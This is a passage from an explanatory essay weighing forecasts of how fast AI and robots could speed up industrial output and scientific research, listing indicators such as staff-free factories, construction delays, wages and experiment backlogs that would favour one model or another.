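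Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and their expectations are weak evidence of how much faster experiments will get.

### What to watch for

Slow industrial growth over the next few years would not refute Binder, whose timeline starts only when machines can do nearly all physical work. Evidence of whether machines are approaching that point will come sooner. The most useful sign would be ordinary factories, in several industries, that run almost around the clock with hardly any staff and produce much more per dollar of plant than factories do now. Robots that needed remote human operators, or worked only on tasks engineers had set up for them, would support Kording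 and Marinescu's view that physical work is much harder to automate.

Binder also assumes that new structures start producing after an average delay of about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If power plants and grid connections keep taking several years even where robots do much of the construction, the doubling time will be much longer than Binder estimates.

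Wages could mislead observers at first, because Binder expects an early investment boom to draw more people into factories, and Kording and Marinescu also expect automation to push workers towards physical jobs. If pay for manual work later fell while physical output kept accelerating, robots would probably be replacing workers, as Binder expects. If manual workers stayed scarce and output levelled off as AI improved, Kording and Marinescu's model would look better.

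The survey would be more informative about research if Codreanu and colleagues repeated it in a few years and also counted completed experiments. A smaller backlog and more confirmed results in animal biology would suggest that AI was getting around Amodei's limits. If backlogs shrank only in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can test ideas on a computer, it would suggest that the physical world was still limiting the pace of research.
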